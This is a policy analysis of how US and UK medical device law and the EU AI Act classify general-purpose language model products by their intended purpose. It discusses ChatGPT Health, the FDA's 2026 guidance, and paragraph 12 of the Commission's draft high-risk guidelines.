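Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, reply that the gap between what a product can do and what its maker intends is not new, citing off-label use. They accept that language models have broader capabilities and that open-ended dialogue makes capability harder to separate from intended use. But they doubt that providers can forecast all the uses that matter, and they would leave part of the oversight to health systems, which see how clinicians use the tool.

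Narrow and general products therefore differ only in degree, which also qualifies premise 3. In *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), Brookings, a US think tank, gives the example of a lending model that takes fixed inputs and predicts whether an applicant will repay. It is hard to imagine anyone using such a model to draft emails. Yet narrow models can have surprising uses too. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who reversed a drug-discovery model's treatment of toxicity and found 40,000 potential biochemical weapons. Changing the use of a general-purpose model takes less effort, because the user only has to type a different question.

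### When the tool supplies the expert judgment

Surgeons decide where to cut, and doctors decide which patients get a drug. Both are trained to make these decisions, so the law can license them and hold them responsible. People who ask a chat app about insulin often do so because they lack this training. Off-label prescribing is therefore a good comparison for a hospital doctor who uses a model outside its declared purpose, but a poor one for a patient at home.

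Coglianese and Crum give an example from outside medicine. A restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. The restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, where a wrong answer could kill someone. The customer can't check the answer, and there may no longer be a waiter to ask the cook.

Coglianese and Crum suggest that anyone who prefers to think of AI as an agent could compare it to an expert who performs many different tasks. They think their analysis would still apply, since the expert's tasks would be just as varied. The law already regulates such people by activity. A doctor, for example, needs a licence to treat patients but not to improve a friend's speech.

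Unlike a human expert, though, a model can't be held responsible. A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose their licence, and someone who practises medicine without one can face prosecution. When a patient uses a model at home, only the provider is left to bear the duties. Premise 2 is therefore weak where a trained professional chooses how to use the model, and much stronger where a member of the public does.

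### Whether the provider can know the uses

Premise 4 combines the claims that the provider can't list the model's uses and that it can't confine them. A complete list does seem impossible. Boine and Rolnick note that developers regularly discover unexpected abilities in their own models. In one demonstration, researchers used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Nobody had built the model to predict reoffending, a use on the draft Act's high-risk list.

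But a provider doesn't need a complete list of uses to find the most dangerous common ones. Coglianese and Crum think developers can observe a broad range of foreseeable uses and might even forecast some with AI. After launch, the provider has records of what people ask. If the app in the example handled ten million conversations a week, about 10,000 of them would be about insulin doses, and a provider that looked would easily find them. Brookings points out that only the companies have the data for a broad picture of use, and that they may be reluctant to share it for competitive reasons.

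AI providers may also have a regulatory reason not to check how their models are used, as the customs case illustrates. Clarendon had imported naphtha, a petroleum product that companies mostly blend into motor fuel. The higher duty applied only if someone proved that this particular naphtha had gone into fuel, and nobody had. The government objected that no importer would volunteer proof that raised its own bill, but the court applied the lower duty because the statute required it. If an AI provider's tier depended on how its model was actually used, the provider would have a similar reason not to look for insulin questions. A regulator would need a right to the usage data, or a rule that puts the burden of proof on the provider.

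The claim about confinement is empirical, and there is some evidence for it. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found that two popular models readily gave device-like advice despite instructions to stay within the FDA's rules.

### Tiers for models and tiers for uses

Even if every premise is true, the argument counts only against giving one tier to something with many uses. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating particular uses and their effects instead of a model's technical specification. An insulin adviser that a firm builds on a general-purpose model can have a risk class like any other insulin adviser. Coglianese and Crum add that regulators could set performance standards for such a product. But for general models, Coglianese and Crum prefer requiring firms to run their own risk-management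 programmes.

The AI Act avoids part of the problem by applying its tiers to systems instead of models. But a general chat app is also a system, so the argument applies to it almost as strongly as to the model inside. Regulators could still set different duties for different uses of the app, but the provider would then have to recognise a question about insulin and handle it differently from a request for a toast.

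## Intended use in medical device law

Under US medical device law, different functions of one product can already have different legal statuses. For each function, the FDA considers what the maker intends it to do. The maker's description counts as evidence of this, as do the product's design and the way the maker sells it.

### What makes software a device

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's advisers, reproduces the statutory definition of a medical device. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component, that meets one of three conditions. The first is that it appears in an official compendium such as the United States Pharmacopoeia. The second is that its intended use is to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The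 third is that its intended use is to affect the structure or a function of the body without relying mainly, as a drug does, on chemical action or metabolism. Congress excluded some kinds of software from the definition in 2016.

Medical software usually qualifies as a device through the second condition, which depends on the software's purpose rather than its ability. A language model that its developer sells for drafting emails normally isn't a device, even if it can calculate an insulin dose. The same is true of a spreadsheet under EU law.

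A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, covers how to establish intent. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from their statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. Suppose a company labels its chat app a writing assistant. An advert inviting people to describe their symptoms would be a statement of medical intent, a screen for entering carbohydrates and blood sugar would be evidence from design, and a sales deal with diabetes clinics would be evidence from distribution. The FDA could weigh any of these against the label.

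### Functions, not models

The FDA applies the definition of a device to each software function, so a product can contain some functions that are devices and others that aren't. If a hospital app books appointments and reads heart tracings, the FDA reviews the heart-tracing function and considers the booking function only for its effect on the heart-tracing function.

A general-purpose model is normally not a device under this approach. The FDA says that developers typically don't create such models for one product and generally don't intend them for medical use. But a firm that builds a medical product on one is making a device. The FDA gives the example of a single model used in two products, one that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. Each product has its own intended use, and the firm selling it is responsible for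 its safety, even though the firm may know little about how the model was trained and have no control over updates.

This avoids giving the model a risk class, but it works only if each function has clear limits. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device requirements for an app that tells people whether published studies report an interaction between a herb and a drug, because the risk is low. A generative version with the same declared use might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice. Similarly, a tool for summarising a doctor's appointment might add a diagnosis the doctor never made. The FDA acknowledges that such behaviour makes it difficult to confirm the limits of intended use and therefore to classify the device. A regulator could treat output the maker didn't intend as a fault in a low-risk product, or as evidence that the design has a riskier purpose than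 the label states.

### The four criteria for decision support

Clinical decision support falls outside the device definition if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from sensors and similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
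3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In its examples, hourly pulse and oxygen readings count as a pattern, while a lung patient's average number of daily steps does not. A general-purpose model can often take both kinds of input in the same text box. If a company invites doctors to paste in a radiologist's written report, its product can meet the first criterion, but not if the company invites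 them to upload the scan for analysis.

The third criterion covers software that informs a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat qualifies. The criterion excludes recommendations to patients or caregivers, and the FDA states that functions providing them "meet the definition of a device".

The fourth criterion excludes urgent decisions because a clinician needs time to check the software's reasoning, so a sepsis alarm fails the criterion. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

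Even without a deadline, the clinician needs enough information to check the tool's recommendation. The FDA recommends disclosing the inputs and explaining in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data used and the clinical results. In one of its examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool is still a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used or which factors drove its suggestions. Disclosure could be harder for a tool built on a general-purpose model, since even the model's developer typically can't know everything in its training data. Showing the guideline behind each answer would help, provided that the answer follows from it.

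In an example similar to the insulin question, the guidance says that software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected activity is a device. It fails the third criterion because the user isn't a health professional, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The example settles the status of a dedicated insulin calculator, but leaves open whether a general chat app that can do the same calculation is intended for that use.

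Congress also limited the exclusion, which doesn't apply to software that meets the criteria for Class III. After notice and a period for comment, the US health secretary can remove the exclusion from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power depends on the software's possible effects on people, so the secretary could use it even where the maker's stated purpose seems harmless.

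### What changed in January 2026

The FDA reissued its guidance documents on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026, and made a minor correction to the decision support document on 29 January. Neither document is legally binding. *Digital Health Policy* (Boubker, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency issued both without a comment period.

The main change to the decision support guidance concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that a single, specific output made the software a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software can recommend one specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and recent treatment. Software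 can also predict a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure and smoking history, but it remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this change perhaps the most significant but also a bit confusing. Under the guidance, a specific output still fails the third criterion, so a tool that gives a single answer is technically a device that the FDA chooses not to regulate. The agency could reverse that choice without a change in the law. Lawyers disagree about how far the revision goes. Boubker calls the two documents a further move towards deregulation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the decision support guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington's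 reading fits better for chatbots that patients use, because the new leniency applies only to tools for professionals.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. A maker can say that an app tracks sleep and exercise, which as part of a healthy lifestyle "may help living well with anxiety", but the policy no longer applies if the maker says the app helps treat an anxiety disorder. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, which isn't a device, from software that links lifestyle to a chronic disease, which gets enforcement discretion.

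The 2026 version added rules for products that use non-invasive sensors to estimate measurements such as blood pressure. This followed a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of wearable trackers. According to Boubker, the letter had left the industry confused about which claims it could make. Such products can now count as wellness products if, among other conditions, they don't guide medical decisions and the maker has validated any values that resemble clinical ones. They can also notify a user that seeing a professional may be helpful, but the notification can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment.

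It would be hard to keep a chatbot that explains blood tests within the limits of the FDA's general wellness policy. If someone asks why their haemoglobin is low, a useful answer would probably mention anaemia and the normal range. The FDA says a product isn't a general wellness product if its interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, even if the maker's advertising doesn't mention them. However, a product outside the policy is a device only if it meets the statutory definition.

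The policy's test for low risk also suits wearables better than chatbots. A product fails the test if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot does none of the physical things on this list, but a wrong answer could still keep someone away from hospital.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

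OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the new guidance. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it can help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and plan diet and exercise. One suggested question is "How's my cholesterol trending?" Anthropic announced a competing product four days later. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*, it also lets consumers connect their medical records.

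In May 2026, Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argued that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the centre, and Alex Peile, a law student, wrote the article. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A product comes under device law if at least one of its functions has an intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, even if another function only supports a healthy lifestyle.
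2. The FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. A disclaimer isn't decisive.
3. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor.
4. If the product has no guardrails to stop this, their absence is an intentional feature of its design.
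5. The intended use of ChatGPT Health therefore includes diagnosis from symptoms, which makes it a device.

Premise 1 is broadly right, but the FDA would focus on the medical function, not necessarily the whole app. Premise 2 follows from the regulation on intent.

On premise 3, OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. That figure covers ChatGPT as a whole and doesn't separate requests for a diagnosis from questions about running shoes or sleep. But with so many users, it is very likely that large numbers describe symptoms and ask what is wrong.

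Premise 4 is the weakest. Martin and Peile state it conditionally and report no test of whether the product has guardrails. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians helped to shape its health answers, including how urgently they should encourage users to see a clinician. That is a safeguard, but it doesn't prevent diagnosis. The premise may also be too broad. A search engine does little to stop people looking up their symptoms, yet few would conclude that its maker intends it for diagnosis.

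Martin and Peile distinguish ChatGPT Health from older websites such as WebMD because it tailors its answers to the user's records. This seems a better basis for the argument than missing guardrails. The FDA said in 2024 that its oversight focuses on generative AI products that analyse a patient's data and give that patient a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation, among others. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to analyse patients' data, so the dispute is about whether it also gives specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations, or only explains results.

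### The case against regulating it

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". KALW (2026), a public radio station in the San Francisco Bay Area, reported that the product might have come under FDA regulation if OpenAI had designed it for those purposes. On this view, a tool that helps someone understand a result before an appointment is closer to a reference book than to a diagnostic test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly asks the FDA in its comments not to use "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. The Chamber is right, but its point doesn't settle whether a particular chatbot is outside the definition.

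Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, made a more practical argument in January. Haynes Boone's *The FDA Opens a Wider Door for Wellness Wearables* (2026) reports his view that a product that simply provides information can do so without FDA regulation. He said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about tools like ChatGPT and Google, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He thought the FDA should guard against major safety concerns rather than shut down a product over one inaccurate result.

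"Information" is a broad category, though. It includes advice on changing an insulin dose, and on the FDA's proposed grid a mistake in that advice has serious consequences. Makary's remark also fits poorly with the agency's guidance of the same week, under which recommendations to patients meet the device definition. Enforcement discretion could reconcile the two, since the FDA can decide that something is a device and still not enforce the device requirements. Even if Martin and Peile are right about the law, that doesn't mean the agency must act.

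*The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that lighter regulation gives consumers the access to diagnostics they want and could reduce costs. It quotes an estimate that wide adoption of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. The estimate covers AI across the health system, so it provides little evidence of how much a consumer chatbot would save or how much regulating one would cost.

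The article also points out that people can already upload laboratory results to ChatGPT, which is a serious problem for any rule that applies only to the dedicated health product. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT Health, its users could ask the same questions in the ordinary chat, without the separate storage and extra privacy protections. The rule would have penalised OpenAI for describing a use without ending that use.

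### What the FDA has done since

The FDA's main step since the Petrie-Flom article was its August discussion paper on generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots were still outside the agency's purview. A spokesperson for the US health department told the outlet that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device. In June, however, the company UpDoc had announced clearance for software that it says uses patient-facing language models.

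Companies have meanwhile adapted to the boundary. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature didn't require an FDA submission before sale.

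Some patient advocates would prefer a rule that doesn't depend on marketing. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies promote them for health. The FDA's 2025 briefing on mental health shows why, since the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Estimates put the number of mental health apps in the tens of thousands, and most are wellness apps that the FDA hasn't reviewed. The agency says users may not know the difference between these apps and authorised devices.

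### A British workshop on two borderline products

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) faces a similar boundary. UK law, like the AI Act, relies on the intended purpose the maker declares. On 5 February 2026, the agency brought together people from industry, healthcare, academia and patient groups to discuss two products built on language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views and states that it is not an MHRA policy position.

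The product TORTUS transcribes medical consultations and drafts clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest UK class, without outside assessment. The delegates discussed when such a tool stops supporting documentation and starts supporting diagnosis or clinical decisions, which would probably put it in a higher class. They didn't find an exact point, and noted that no established standards exist for benchmarking such products.

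They did identify ways note-taking can become riskier without any new medical claim. An error in summarising a patient's allergies could matter far more than another error in the same note. Closer integration with electronic health records could also make errors more severe. And as the tool becomes more accurate, doctors may stop checking its notes, which would make the human check less useful.

The other product was Nu, a health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan, which currently presents it as a wellness tool and not a medical device. Numan plans to add personalised explanations of blood tests. Delegates thought the use of an individual's medical data was a key factor. In their view, Nu would come close to being a medical device if it interpreted someone's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or if Numan explicitly claimed it could. The surrounding service matters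 too. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

The delegates also thought a chatbot's wording mattered. In their view, "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user and didn't seem to be medical advice. This test is as weak as a disclaimer, since any provider can add "may". It is also hard to reconcile with the MHRA's explanation of its classification rules, under which an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis if the user is a lay person. The delegates were themselves unsure whether telling someone they are anaemic, as opposed to low in iron, is a direct diagnosis.

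The delegates felt that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" isn't enough if the product then gives a definitive diagnosis, and that a product's status should depend on its actual functions and risks. Disclaimers also do little to prevent misuse, and lay users may not notice when a product has moved beyond the purpose its maker validated. The delegates wanted technical limits instead, such as confining answers to predefined uses, disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, or directing users to a professional when they enter something high-risk.

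But delegates saw that these limits could drive users away. If Nu refuses to say what a low iron result might mean, the user can paste the result into a general chatbot, which may answer at once and has no medical validation. Making the regulated product safer might not protect patients who stop using it.

The delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would remove the competitive disadvantage for regulated tools, but it would also take useful explanations away from people who have no regulated alternative. The MHRA would struggle to require it under current law, because a general chatbot with no declared medical purpose normally isn't a medical device. Delegates also suggested that makers of borderline products publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a device and how they stop it from becoming one. The MHRA wouldn't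 enforce these statements, for the same reason.

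## Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

EU law also starts from what a product is for, but it relies more on the provider's own words than US device law does. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the setting and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and other statements, and technical documentation. The FDA can also consider how a company designs and distributes a product, neither of which is in the EU definition.

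Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that doesn't fit the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Suppose a provider sells a writing assistant and says it isn't for recruitment. If a manager uploads forty job applications and asks it to rank them, that is reasonably foreseeable misuse, because the provider excluded this use but it was easy to predict.

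Both routes into the high-risk tier under Article 6 depend on intended purpose. On the product-law route, it helps determine whether a system counts as a safety component, or whether medical software counts as a device. On the Annex III route, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under a listed use, before any exception applies. A system whose purpose includes none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk by this route, whatever its capabilities. According to the law firm briefing *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, from Arthur Cox, the provider must assess this before sale, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly after a system is classified as high-risk, when Article 9 requires its provider to manage the risks of such misuse. Providers of other systems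 have no equivalent duty.

In some of the European Commission's examples, tools with nearly the same technical ability are classified differently because their purposes differ. A tool that compares CVs with a job description and scores the applicants for a recruiter is high-risk. A tool that makes the same comparison for an applicant, and suggests how to improve the CV, falls outside Annex III because the applicant controls it and only the applicant sees the advice. Software that suggests how precedents apply to a case is high-risk if the provider intends it for judges, but not if it is for the parties' lawyers. A general assistant can do all of these things, so its purpose can't be determined from its abilities.

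### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission deals with such assistants in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. It can be applied in five steps:

1. Gather the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation.
2. Check whether they present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
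3. If they do, check whether they also consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses.
4. If they don't, treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
5. If they do contain an exclusion, compare it with everything else the provider has published. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote the excluded use.

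The Commission wants any limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all the materials. This partly addresses Boine and Rolnick's worry, raised about an earlier draft of the Act, that providers could escape the high-risk duties just by adding an exclusion. Under paragraph 12, a provider's advertising would also have to match the exclusion.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, apparently with no change to paragraph 12. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a web page with summaries and examples, describes formal adoption as still to come. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has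 said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them would need documented reasons. Authorities can make a provider correct a wrong classification, and can penalise one that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### Three assistants

Suppose three companies sell almost identical office assistants built on the same model. They differ only in what they write about recruitment.

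| What the provider writes | Status of ranking job applicants | Result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|
| "An assistant for any task", with no exclusions | Intended purpose | High-risk |
| Excludes recruitment in every document and never shows it as an example | Foreseeable misuse | Not high-risk on account of recruitment |
| Excludes recruitment in its terms, but advertises "Shortlist your next hire in minutes" | Intended purpose | High-risk |

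Annex III covers grading students, assessing creditworthiness and many other uses besides recruitment. Even if the company excludes recruitment everywhere, paragraph 12 makes its assistant high-risk if the company presents it as broadly applicable and says nothing about the other uses. To avoid this, the company would have to exclude every listed use or describe the product much more narrowly. A single line such as "not for high-risk uses" may not be concrete enough, since few customers know what Annex III contains.

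An exclusion can also shift the provider's obligations to the customer. A business that ranks applicants with the "any task" assistant is the deployer of a high-risk system, and the assistant's provider has to meet the provider's obligations. If the business uses the assistant that excludes recruitment, it may take on those obligations itself under Article 25. The applicants get the same ranking in both cases, but in the second the obligations may fall on a business that knows much less than the assistant's provider about how the assistant works.

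Paragraph 12 probably matters less for the insulin question. An assistant can be high-risk through medical device law only if it is a medical device, and that law has its own test of intended purpose. The "any task" assistant could therefore be high-risk because it can rank CVs but not because it can suggest an insulin dose, even though a wrong dose would usually do more harm than a bad CV ranking.

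Real providers often resemble the company with the contradictory advertising. According to the law firm briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (DLA Piper, 2026), many market their products for wide-ranging uses and explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions. A provider that does this can't rely on the kind of acceptable-use exclusion Bertuzzi reported. Allowing hiring decisions on condition that a person reviews them wouldn't help much either, because that is an instruction for using the assistant in recruitment.

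DLA Piper describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may be hard to rebut. The firm also argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which mentions only the provider's intention. The firm's view better describes how a customer can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25.

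### Whether capability is enough

When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups had warned the draft could put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk tier. In a September submission, the software industry association BSA (2026) said the Commission had abandoned the Act's risk-based approach. BSA reads the draft as making a general-purpose system high-risk if any potential high-risk use downstream "is not prevented".

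The Substack writer abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, calls the industry's argument a straw man because paragraph 12 doesn't make every capable model high-risk. This reading is closer to the text than the industry's. A capable system is high-risk under the paragraph only if the provider also presents it broadly and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. To exclude a use, the provider has to describe the limit but doesn't have to make the use impossible. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission says that software for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk just because it could evaluate an offer from a self-employed person.

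But BSA has a point about the practical effect. Companies nearly always sell general assistants as broadly applicable, and such assistants can do much of what Annex III lists, so a provider that says nothing about high-risk uses would end up in the high-risk tier by default. Whether this is a fault depends on how hard it is to exclude those uses convincingly. A company selling a writing tool may be able to do so quickly, but one whose customers include recruiters and banks would have to give up some of its advertising, and perhaps some customers.

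BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. That would change less than BSA seems to hope, because the sentence before it already makes a broadly presented system high-risk if the provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses. To get the result it wants, BSA would need the Commission to drop the presumption that such a system is high-risk.

The draft's treatment of elections suggests another solution. Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote, and the European Commission says a system must be aimed at this, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general-purpose chatbot falls outside this category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as telling users that it can't give voting advice or giving only neutral facts about parties and procedures. Here the Commission considers how the product behaves as well as how the provider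 describes it.

The Commission doesn't say whether the same reasoning applies to recruitment. An assistant's refusal to rank job applicants seems at least as good evidence of its provider's intention as a clause in the terms of service, and it protects applicants better. If the Commission said so in the final guidelines, providers would have a reason to build their written limits into their assistants.

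Civil society groups also want changes, mostly in the other direction. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the response of CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation. CDT Europe thinks several exclusions in the draft rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, and wants more systems for educational assessment, welfare administration and migration management in the high-risk tier. It also points out that a general-purpose model may become high-risk because of how someone deploys it, even if the original provider didn't intend that use, and asks the Commission to specify when the deployer becomes responsible. BSA likewise wants the guidelines to follow the division of duties in Article 25, on which the Commission is preparing separate guidelines.

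### Foreseeable misuse and intended purpose

Paragraphs 10 and 12 of the draft seem to conflict. In paragraph 10, the European Commission says that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. In paragraph 12, it treats reasonable foreseeability as a reason to include a use in the intended purpose. If managers can reasonably be expected to rank applicants with a general assistant, doing so could be misuse under paragraph 10 and intended use under paragraph 12.

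The paragraphs are compatible if the provider's exclusions are considered first. A use that the provider has clearly and consistently excluded is misuse, however predictable it is. If the provider presents the system as suitable for everything and excludes nothing, a predictable high-risk use is part of the system's intended purpose. Foreseeability then matters only where the provider has said nothing about the use. This reading also fits the ordinary meaning of misuse, because a product sold for any task is hard to misuse.

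The first of this reading's two weaknesses is legal. Article 3(12) refers to a use "as specified in" the provider's information, and a use the provider doesn't mention isn't specified. The words "any task" arguably specify recruitment along with everything else, so the presumption is well supported for the assistant sold that way. It is weaker for a product whose provider lists twenty office tasks, none of them in Annex III, and doesn't mention other uses. A provider could also point to the 2026 amendment, which bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate certain sexual images without adequate safeguards. Legislators made a system's legal status depend on foreseeable results in that amendment, but not in Article 6.

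The other weakness, a practical one, is that a clear exclusion takes a use out of the intended purpose without making it any rarer. If the provider excludes all the listed uses, its assistant isn't high-risk, so the provider has no duty under Article 9 to manage the misuse it can foresee. If 2% of the assistant's 50,000 business customers ranked applicants with it despite the exclusion, the provider would have fewer duties towards the applicants of those 1,000 employers than if it had never mentioned recruitment. The provider of the "any task" assistant would have to test for discrimination and keep logs even if only ten customers used it for hiring.

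There is still a case for letting providers exclude uses. A company that really does sell a writing tool shouldn't have to prepare for every job a customer might give it, and if providers couldn't exclude uses, almost every chatbot would face the full high-risk duties. But the case is strongest where the exclusion affects what customers do. Paragraph 12 tests whether a provider's statements agree with one another, which a regulator can check by reading them, without having to look at how people use the product.

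### Human review

According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier under Annex III by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system falls under a listed use. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk, as Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* also explains. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the tier isn't limited to systems that make decisions.

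Human involvement can still help a provider show that a system qualifies for an exception under Article 6(3), for example because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. A tool may be preparatory if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome in the official's current case. In recruitment, a system doesn't qualify if it "appreciably influences" the decision. One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews each file, but in high-volume hiring an employer may exclude the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files.

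Influence is hard to assess for general assistants because it depends on the user. One manager might read all forty applications and glance at the assistant's ranking afterwards, while another reads only the top five. DLA Piper thinks regulators may need to assess material influence in light of how organisations actually deploy a tool, but the provider has to classify the system before anyone deploys it. The provider of a dedicated CV-ranking product can reasonably assume that customers will rely on the ranking. The provider of a general assistant knows much less about how customers will use it, which is another reason the classification depends on what the provider has written.

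### Linked systems and agents

When several AI systems work together on a task, the European Commission treats them as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. In one example, a tool for judges groups the facts of similar cases, searches earlier decisions and suggests text for the judgment. The grouping function could qualify for an exception by itself, but not as part of this tool.

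The same rule covers AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision, if their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. For example, a company might sell a recruitment agent that puts CVs into a standard layout, ranks the applicants and schedules interviews. The Commission gives organising CVs and scheduling interviews as examples of functions that can be exempt, but this agent uses the organised CVs to rank applicants, so organising them is part of the high-risk system. The scheduling function is more likely to fall outside that system, provided it only finds free slots for people already chosen. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out for components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

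BSA objects that a low-risk system shouldn't become high-risk merely because another company builds it into a high-risk one. The draft is ambiguous on this point. Under paragraph 75, the combined system is high-risk, which wouldn't necessarily burden the maker of each part. But under paragraph 90, a system that would otherwise be exempt "will still be classified as high-risk" if it forms part of such a combination. Read literally, this could make a simple CV formatter high-risk once a customer connects it to someone else's ranking tool. The company selling the formatter has to classify it before that happens, and might never learn of the connection. BSA's request to align these paragraphs with Article 25 therefore seems reasonable, since that article can put the duties on the customer who changed the purpose.

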